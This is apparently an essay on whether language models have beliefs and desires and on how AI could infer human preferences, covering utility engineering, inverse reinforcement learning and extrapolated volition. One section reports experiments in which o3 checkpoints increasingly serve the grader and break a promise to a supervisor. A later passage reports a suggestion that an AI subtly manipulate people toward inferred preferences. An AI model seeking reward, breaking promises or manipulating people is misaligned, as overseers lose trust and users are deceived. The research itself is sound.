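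Smolin and Wilder stress that they tested only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts. A bigger gap for alignment is that 12 of the 13 decisions came with a goal attached. For example, the prompt specified how bad it was to miss a sick patient. The experiment therefore shows that strong models can act on a belief to serve an aim someone else has stated. Testing whether they have aims of their own would require prompts that don't supply one.

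### Preferences over 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

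They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the kayak to a horse, the horse to ten dollars, and ten dollars to the kayak. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

They also tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)), where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are one point apart and each variance is one half, the model picks the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. This formula is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model that developers use for human raters, and it fitted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones.

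A utility that only summarises a model's answers to "A or B" questions would barely count as a value, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities still don't explain many of the choices.

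Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, seemed to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, *U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. On such a curve, a small constant gap in utility between two countries becomes a large ratio of lives. If *a* were 0.2 for both countries, a gap of only 0.46, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3, would make one life in the favored country equal to ten in the other.

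### When the model may answer "no preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the form of the question had produced the ranking of countries. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two scales. The first had four points and forced the model to lean one way or the other, and GPT-4o ranked some countries above others, much as before. The second added a neutral fifth point, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison, so all 11 countries came out equal.

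Other models' answers to other questions were also unstable. When Khan and colleagues gave five models questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answer options often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries. In a hiring exercise, models compared two versions of a cover letter written to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons first changed some of their ratings a great deal. Models also did poorly when prompted to answer like people from a particular country. Even with optimised prompts, their answers differed from people's answers by almost twice as much, on average, as different countries' answers differed from one another.

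Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their utilities were robust to translation into six other languages, typing errors and different labels for the options. The two sets of findings are compatible, because those checks always gave the model exactly two answers to choose from. They had also found that models sometimes pick "A" whatever it stands for, and took this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. In support, they showed that the utilities fit better when such answers count as ties.

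Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to the way researchers ask. This seems right for the country rankings, at least as a warning. If a mother can rescue only one of her two children, nobody infers from her choice that she valued the other less. But if she picked the same child in every version of the story, we might wonder whether she did. If GPT-4o's lean were only a way of breaking ties, it should also disappear when the other option saves ten times as many lives. The exchange rates suggest that it does not, and Khan and colleagues did not estimate such rates.

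GPT-4o may treat lives as equal regardless of nationality when it has a neutral option, but favor some nationalities when forced to choose. Which behavior matters depends on how the model is used, since a chatbot can decline to rank nationalities but a system that assigns the last ambulance has to choose who gets it. Khan and colleagues re-ran only the comparison of countries, so their result doesn't show that a model with a neutral option would be indifferent between other outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid.

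### Finding out whom a model serves

Suppose a schoolboy writes neat essays, and we wonder whether he wants to please his teacher or his parents. If both like neatness, watching him won't tell us. We could tell him that his teacher likes long essays and his parents like short ones, and tell his identical twin the reverse. If each boy then writes essays of the length he thinks the teacher likes, we can conclude that they want to please the teacher.

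Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with copies of OpenAI's o3. The grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers in training, took the teacher's place. They used versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. To change what a copy believed, they trained it on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks, the technique Slocum and colleagues used to implant a false belief about a baking temperature. In one copy's documents, the grader favored single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership favored double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

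The researchers used this elaborate method because simpler ones could mislead them. When a prompt described the grader's taste, models sometimes suspected a test, and one sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. Changing one belief at a time was also misleading. A model the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It changed its style because it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, even though it didn't care about EU law itself.

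As training went on, the copies sided more and more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using that tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if they had taught it the opposite. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

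The team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a simpler case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party. The test mostly identified the right party, but in three of four settings the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. They also needed many attempts to get the method to work, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

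The researchers used folk psychology to decide what to vary and what to control for. They reasoned that if a model wants the grader's approval, changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. They added the second party because a belief about one person's wishes can alter beliefs about another's. An eliminativist could describe the experiment and its results without mentioning beliefs or desires, as one set of documents causing one kind of output, but it is hard to see how anyone would have designed the experiment from that description.

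A model might serve the grader because it wants approval for its own sake, or because it wants to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since their experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

### Values that don't travel

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement by the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, that alignment training often generalises poorly. According to the update, efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a problem for the view that training gives a model values, since we expect values to hold across many situations.

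One explanation is that the model had no general value, only separate habits for separate settings. Another is that it has a general aim, but not the one its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues suggest that its aim may be to please graders, in which case alignment training may have taught it only what graders reward in the training settings. A copy of the model given new beliefs about the grader should abandon its good behaviour if the second explanation is right, but not if the first is.

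The o3 results give some support to each. The shift towards the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on the promise task, but weaker and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer exercises. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a feature of a model in a particular range of situations. A developer could work with values that are limited in this way, but she would have to test the model in the situations where people would use it, because a model that keeps its promises to programmers might not keep them to patients.

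Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues' method compares what the two copies do, so it doesn't depend on written reasoning.

### Is being predictable enough?

Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Most such sceptics think a belief requires more than a pattern in behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) sorts these views by what they require. Some interpretationists add a background condition, for instance so that thermometers don't count as having beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness could be at most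 a borderline believer. Representationalists, probably the majority among philosophers of mind, require inner states that represent things in the world and help produce action in the right way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems meet most of these demands. Their main example is a simulated town whose inhabitants each combine a language model with a file of memories, plans and goals in plain English. One inhabitant's file gave her the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like, which would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. But a programmer had typed in the goal, and deleting that line would presumably have ended her interest, so some people will see her as an actor following a script. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a goal's origin doesn't settle whether it is a desire,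 and that human desires have causes too.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, were more cautious. They thought there was strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. But desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for those suggestive at best. The newer experiments considerably improve the evidence on belief. The evidence on desire is still mixed. Mazeika and colleagues' data contain few preference cycles, a ranking disappears when a neutral answer is available, and one model increasingly tends to serve its grader.

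### What follows about people

Folk psychology could be false of people even though it works for language models. The models learned from text in which people explain one another by beliefs and desires, and then from raters who preferred sensible, consistent replies. A system trained this way might behave as folk psychology says people do, even if people don't. If every novel and medical book had explained people's behaviour by the four humours, a model trained on them could play an angry man convincingly. We could then predict the model well by assuming it had too much yellow bile, even though the theory of humours is false.

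A realist can answer that the text also records what people did, and that a badly wrong theory would not have fitted those records for so long. This argument has some merit, but the people who wrote the records already thought in terms of beliefs and desires, and that influenced what they chose to mention.

The experiments weaken Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that if certain neural network models of the mind are right, there are no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's models are also neural networks, and a single degree of belief predicts the behaviour of the stronger ones well, wherever they store it. This won't satisfy someone who thinks beliefs must be separate parts of a system, but it does show that a network can produce the behaviour that leads people to talk about beliefs.

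Researchers can't run quite the same tests on people, because a doctor who answered 16 questions about one patient would remember her earlier answers and try to be consistent. If researchers solved this problem, doctors might well score below GPT-5.6 Terra, since people are known to be sensitive to wording. The stance view would then seem to imply that the model believes things about kidney disease more fully than the doctor does, which critics would call absurd. Dennett could answer that a doctor's beliefs also explain what she says to her family, what she reads and what she worries about, and that 16 questions cover very little of this.

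Højmark and colleagues' method is even harder to apply to people, because it requires two copies of the subject and the freedom to deceive both. A developer can copy and deceive her model but not its users, so she may learn more about what the model wants than about what its users want.

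## A proof that behaviour alone does not fix preferences

A developer can watch what her users do and infer what they want. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function. This is useful because nobody knows how to write a reward function for, say, scrambling an egg.

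In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Economists have long done something similar. One team inferred Danes' preferences about cars, then predicted what they would buy under tax rates Denmark had never tried. Past sales alone could not have supported that prediction, because the tax had hardly changed.

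To infer what people want from what they choose, researchers have to assume something about how wants lead to choices. They usually assume "noisy rationality", which means that people choose better options more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(*Q*/σ), where *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and σ measures how noisy their choices are. With two options and σ equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The assumption allows for random mistakes, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly.

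*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. If we assume she is noisily rational, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A system that attributed her behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

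### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

The proof describes a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Her policy π is a list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if *p*(*R*) = π.

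Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Maria's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting honesty, money or the extinction of the tiger, given the right planner. Watching her for longer would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

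An AI can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, under some reward function it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Three readings of Martin's evenings

Armstrong and Mindermann identify three pairs that fit any behaviour. Suppose we see Martin, the smoker who wishes he could quit, smoke after dinner when he is alone or with friends, and abstain when his daughter visits. In the table, the first number in each pair is his reward for smoking and the second is his reward for abstaining.

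| Evening | What Martin does | Perfectly rational | Perfectly anti-rational | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Smokes | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| With friends | Smokes | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Daughter visiting | Abstains | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

On the first reading, Martin always picks the option with the higher reward, and he gets reward for doing exactly what he does. On the second, he always picks the option with the lower reward. On the third, he wants nothing and follows the rule "smoke unless your daughter is here".

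All three readings predict the same choices, but an assistant that tried to increase Martin's reward would act differently under each. Under the first reading, it would supply cigarettes when he is alone or with friends. Under the second, it would keep cigarettes from him on those evenings and urge him to take one when his daughter is there. Under the third, it would have no reason to do anything. His friends would prefer a fourth reading, that he wants to abstain every evening but gives in to his craving unless his daughter is there. This reading fits his choices no better than the other three.

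Martin's statement that he wants to quit does not settle the matter, because saying so is also behaviour, and each reading can explain it. The rational Martin gets a reward for saying those words, and the anti-rational Martin says them because they are the worst thing he could say. To treat his statement as evidence of his preferences, we have to assume that he is fairly sincere and knows what he wants.

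### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

These readings look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

We can compute Martin's behaviour from any pair that fits him by running the planner on the reward function. That instruction is short, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three pairs in the table is the behaviour plus a few lines of code. For the rational pair, these lines give one point for doing what Martin does and none for anything else, then pick the option with the most points. If the shortest program for his behaviour takes a million bits and the extra lines take a few hundred, all three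 pairs are within about a thousandth of the minimum length.

We can also turn any pair that fits the behaviour into its opposite by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs back before using them. So the sensible account, on which Martin wants to be healthy and sometimes lapses, has an opposite account that takes only a little more code. On the opposite account, he wants to ruin his health, and smoking is one of the few things he does that serve this goal.

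Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the three contrived ones. They point out that a sensible account must describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

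This is the weakest part of their case. A sensible account of Martin is complicated, but so is his behaviour, and the sensible account might be the shortest way to produce it. If his brain contains something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for his behaviour may contain them too. The three contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because each has to include that program. An argument like theirs also seems to threaten physics, since we could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens.

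Armstrong replied that physicists with unlimited data and computing power could solve their problem, whereas someone who could predict everything Martin does would still have to decide which of his acts are mistakes. That is true, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. The sign reversal is a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible account is the shortest, it is only a few lines of code shorter than its opposite, and that difference could change with the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

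### How each view reads the theorem

The theorem shows that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences, but those preferences could still be real. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers multiply to 12, we can't tell whether they are 3 and 4 or −3 and −4, but we don't conclude that the numbers don't exist. The theorem also doesn't show that people consist of a planner and a reward function, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume this from the start.

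A realist can say that one pair is true of Martin but that his behaviour is poor evidence of which one. The realist will want to look for other evidence, probably in the brain.

Dennett's starting assumptions about people's rationality and basic desires rule out the anti-rational and indifferent Martins, so the theorem shows how much those assumptions matter. The theorem is a bigger problem for Dennett's test of whether a pattern is real, because the contrived pairs compress Martin's behaviour about as well as anything can. Interpreters using these different pairs agree on every prediction about Martin but on none of his desires, unlike Dennett's two interpreters of Ella, who agreed about most of hers. Armstrong describes dividing a person into a planner and a reward function as basically an intentional stance, and does not think the division is a natural fact about the world.

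The theorem gives an eliminativist no reason to prefer the indifferent reading, because the other readings are about as simple. She may still like it, since on that reading Martin has behaviour but no desires. She can fairly say that once we know someone's whole policy, attributing desires to him adds nothing to our predictions. The realist can answer that nobody knows a whole policy, and that desires help us fill in the parts we don't know. Someone who holds the fragmentation view would object to the prior assumption that Martin has a single reward function.

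### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann think researchers need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't establish. They compare this to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Shah and colleagues tested whether fairly weak assumptions would be enough to infer preferences from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that she is close to rational or that researchers already know what she wants in some of the tasks. Either of the last two assumptions counts against the sign-reversed reading. They simulated agents that moved around a grid with various biases, such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned. Learning the bias could work better than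 assuming the wrong one, but the network planned inaccurately enough to outweigh the benefit. The agents were simulated and the networks date from 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence about what newer systems could learn from people.

Most researchers assume noisy rationality, but even if they are right, some ambiguity about preferences remains. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in one environment fixes rewards only up to a "potential", however much data there is. Roughly speaking, a potential is a bonus that a person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Suppose one walker gains five points for taking the north path, the only way into a park, and loses five for leaving the park, while another walker doesn't care about either. If they always start and finish outside the park, they will take the same routes, because the gain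 and the loss cancel out. But if the council reroutes the path around the park, the first walker keeps her five points and will take a detour to use it.

Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines her rewards, apart from a constant that makes no difference. So watching the walkers after the council's change would help. Observing a second environment would not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

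The assumption of rationality also has to be very accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the three most common models of how people choose. Each includes a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If researchers get this factor even slightly wrong, the reward function they infer may be almost unrelated to the true one, and none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

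This result is about the worst case, not how often such errors happen, and Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study in which a more accurate model of the person reduced the error. But the usual models are often more than slightly wrong. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, yet some of them would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, and no single discount factor can produce both choices.

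### Using people's shared theory of mind

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, although the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong thinks these assumptions make up a human theory of mind, which feels simple to us but is very hard to write in code.

That difficulty now seems smaller in practice. Language models have absorbed much of folk psychology from their training text, and a good model would probably draw on it to suggest that Martin wants to quit and is struggling. The assumptions that make value learning possible are therefore largely the ones that eliminativists reject, and an AI that adopts them will repeat whatever mistakes they contain. A defender can answer that some of these assumptions, such as that people generally dislike pain, are much safer than the theory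 as a whole. Even that modest assumption would rule out the interpretation that everyone wants to suffer but is bad at achieving it.

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider evidence from inside the agent. In their example, Alice plays poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he has one particular pair of cards. He bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better one. She would call in either case. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when that chance is high or when it is low.

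This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and the parts of a brain have no labels. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed it would not, unless we also had a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Martin's case suggests this guess was right, since telling his craving from his pleasure didn't settle which the assistant should serve.

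### Armstrong's plan for building a utility function

In 2019, Armstrong proposed a way to combine these replies. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring.

The plan starts from "partial preferences". These exist in a person's mental models and compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as walking down an alley with or without a risk of being mugged. Because they are inner states, the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to them. Armstrong acknowledges that the facts don't force us to count them as a person's preferences. The AI would find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put people in unusual states of mind. It would then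 extend these preferences to new situations, weight them by their strength and add them up. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as Martin's wish not to crave cigarettes, would raise or lower the weights of the others.

Suppose Martin's craving has a weight of 5 and his enjoyment a weight of 1, both in favour of smoking, while his concern for his health has a weight of 4 against it. Smoking wins by 6 to 4. If his wish to be free of the craving halves its weight, smoking loses by 3.5 to 4. If the wish reduces the craving by only a fifth, smoking wins by 5 to 4. Armstrong hopes such details will not matter much, because any reasonable version should avoid disasters. That may be so, but they matter a great deal to Martin because they decide whether smoking wins.

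One critic said he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, so he couldn't see how machine learning would extend his preference to every possible case. Armstrong agreed that standard methods could not yet do this. He also expected people to object when a machine told them what their true preferences were, and suggested that, if the result seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. Such manipulation would remove one of the few checks on whether the AI had got their preferences right.

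The plan doesn't require people to have consistent preferences, only many small, often conflicting "partial preferences". This suits a realist who expects to correct much of folk psychology. An eliminativist will expect the search for partial preferences to find nothing. Armstrong gave the plan at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

### Inferring values from other values

Even a system that read behaviour correctly would see only a small part of what people value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because he can infer this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy. De Font-Reaulx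 takes values to be psychological facts and argues that they are structured enough for an AI to infer one from another.

In his main example, Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes she cares about. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. That reduction is worth 6. If a sore arm is worth −1 to her, vaccination is worth 5. If she were already immune, vaccination would be worth −1 and she would have no reason to get it.

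A plain utility function would record that Miriam values vaccination and dislikes flu, but not that she values vaccination because it prevents flu. An AI that saw her get the injection might conclude that she likes being vaccinated, and keep booking appointments after flu had disappeared. If it knew her reason, it would stop, and it could also predict her view of a new treatment she had not yet been offered.

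This is an improvement, but the theorem still applies. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people choose what they expect to serve their other values, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. Suppose instead that Miriam wants the flu and always chooses what she values least. Having the flu is now worth 100 to her and vaccination −5, so she still gets vaccinated. All the links between her values remain, with every sign reversed. But if we assume that she dislikes being ill, the rest of the structure follows, so an AI may need only a few such assumptions to infer many values.

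The approach works less well where people's wants don't follow from their other values. For example, Martin knows that smoking harms him and wants to be healthy, but he still craves a cigarette. De Font-Reaulx raises a different difficulty: someone might smoke only because he falsely believes it is harmless. Even if an AI inferred all the smoker's beliefs and values correctly, it would still have to choose between what he wants now and what he would want if he knew the truth.

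## Extrapolated volition and the choice blindness experiments

One answer is that the AI should go by what the smoker would want if he knew the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, based an alignment target for a superintelligent AI on this answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should extrapolate the volition of the whole human species and act where the results agree.

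### From Fred's diamond to humanity's wish

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

Under the full definition, the AI should do much more than correct a wrong guess. It should work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. If Fred knew more, he would choose box B. Thinking faster can also improve people's methods. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.

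The condition that we be more like the people we wish we were matters when someone has a desire he rejects. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. For the same reason, Martin's craving for cigarettes probably wouldn't count as part of his. Yudkowsky includes the clause about growing up together because people influence one another's development, and an AI that modelled each person in isolation would get them wrong.

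The AI then has to combine billions of these results. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust each one. "Spread" is high when the AI can't predict where a person's extrapolation would end up. "Muddle" is high when the person's wishes contradict one another, for example if she would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. Volitions cohere where many people agree strongly, with little spread or muddle. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the process isn't a majority vote.

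Yudkowsky requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the results are too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

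He meant all this only as a starting point. The AI's first job would be to work out what procedure people would want it to follow, and it might then replace itself with something quite different. He was already revising his rules for weighing agreement when he published them, because he worried that they would make the programmers' first version too hard to improve.

### An aeroplane built on Aristotle's physics

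In 2013 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong asked whether this plan depends on eliminativism being false. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to look at a brain, filter out the noise and project its desires and values forward. But people coined the words "desire" and "value" when they knew nothing about how brains work. If nothing in the brain corresponds to these words, the contributor suggested, extrapolating desires and values might at worst be like using Aristotle's physics to build a better aeroplane.

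The comparison with Aristotle's physics holds in at least one way. Aristotle's physics describes everyday motion fairly well. A cart stops when the ox stops pulling, and a stone falls faster than a feather. The theory fails far from such cases. Folk psychology successfully predicts that Anna will take her umbrella, but the AI would have to predict what Anna would want after centuries of thought in the company of people much wiser than anyone alive. Nobody has tested folk psychology under those conditions, and Turchin warned that equally good descriptions of a person diverge there.

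Errors in extrapolation would also be hard to detect, because an extrapolation based on bad psychology would still produce an answer, and we would have no correct answer to compare it with. Aeroplane designers who relied on bad physics would see that something was wrong when the aeroplane failed to fly.

Yudkowsky has a partial reply. His AI starts from the state of the brain rather than a list of desires, and he writes that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions". He also wants the attempt to fail visibly if it rests on a mistake. For example, if human judgment turned out to depend on some special power of carbon atoms, the AI would fail to predict people's moral judgments and would stop. But this safeguard works only when predictions fail. If eliminativists are right, the AI might predict every word people would ever say and still be wrong to treat any of those words as expressing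 a desire.

Someone who holds the fragmentation view has a milder objection. Martin has a craving, a pleasure and a wish to quit, and nothing in his brain determines which of them to extrapolate. The clause about the people we wish we were favours the wish to quit. That may well be the right choice, but it comes from Yudkowsky's definition rather than from Martin's brain.

### A target that doesn't mention desires

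The best repair is to define the target by a physical process rather than by what people would want. Designers describe a situation in which someone deliberates, and tell the AI to adopt whatever that person finally writes down. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) works out a precise version. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding its goal instead of the goal itself.

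Paul Christiano's procedure begins with an exact mathematical model of a human brain. The designers specify a simulated environment for it, with enormous computing power and as much time as it needs. The simulated person thinks, perhaps for centuries, and eventually produces a utility function, which becomes the AI's goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the idea, compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is a single exact number that we can't work out directly. The AI would have to estimate the utility function the simulated person would produce, just as mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a large number without listing them.

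An eliminativist can accept every term in this definition, because the brain, environment, length of time and output it mentions all exist whether or not desires do. *Indirect decision theory*, by contrast, defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Judging is an attitude, so this version still depends on folk psychology. Defining the value as the number the writer would type after that process removes this attitude.

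Realists and Dennett's followers can accept the reworded definition too, so engineers could adopt it without waiting for philosophers to agree about the mind. Christiano claimed that his proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Why anyone should obey the output

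The process ends with a string of symbols on a simulated page, and we need some reason to act on that string rather than one typed at random. Normally, we take people's considered conclusions seriously because we think they have found out what they want, or what is good. The eliminativist can't give the first reason. She could give the second if she had evidence that people who think for centuries get closer to the truth about what is good. She might test this on easy moral questions, but she needs the process for hard ones, and success on the easy questions may not carry over.

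Even a realist needs an argument for aligning AI with human preferences. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that it is far from obvious that these preferences are the right target, and they point out that some humans are sadists. A sadist with unlimited time to think might become a more sophisticated sadist.

The designers would also have to decide whose brain to simulate, from what point in that person's life, in what surroundings and for how long. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so perhaps the simulated person should never be hungry. But people care about others who are starving partly because they know what hunger is like. Each decision could change the output, and physics provides no basis for making it.

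If the simulated person went mad from loneliness, or a simulated group bullied its last dissenter into agreeing, we would throw out the result. We would then be using a standard that doesn't come from the process, so the process can't be what makes an answer right and is at best a good way of finding the right answer.

A defender could accept this and compare the process to a jury. We follow juries' verdicts, even though they are sometimes wrong, because we have no better procedure. That is a reasonable defence, but we would lose confidence in juries if six of them heard the same case and gave six different verdicts. Similarly, if deliberation uncovers something that was already in a person, separate simulations of her should mostly agree. Nobody can run this test because nobody can simulate a human brain, but psychologists have tested whether people explaining their choices report reasons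 they already had or make up new ones.

### Reasons for choices people never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

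People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting the swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. People missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. They noticed more when they could look for as long as they liked, but still missed most swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness".

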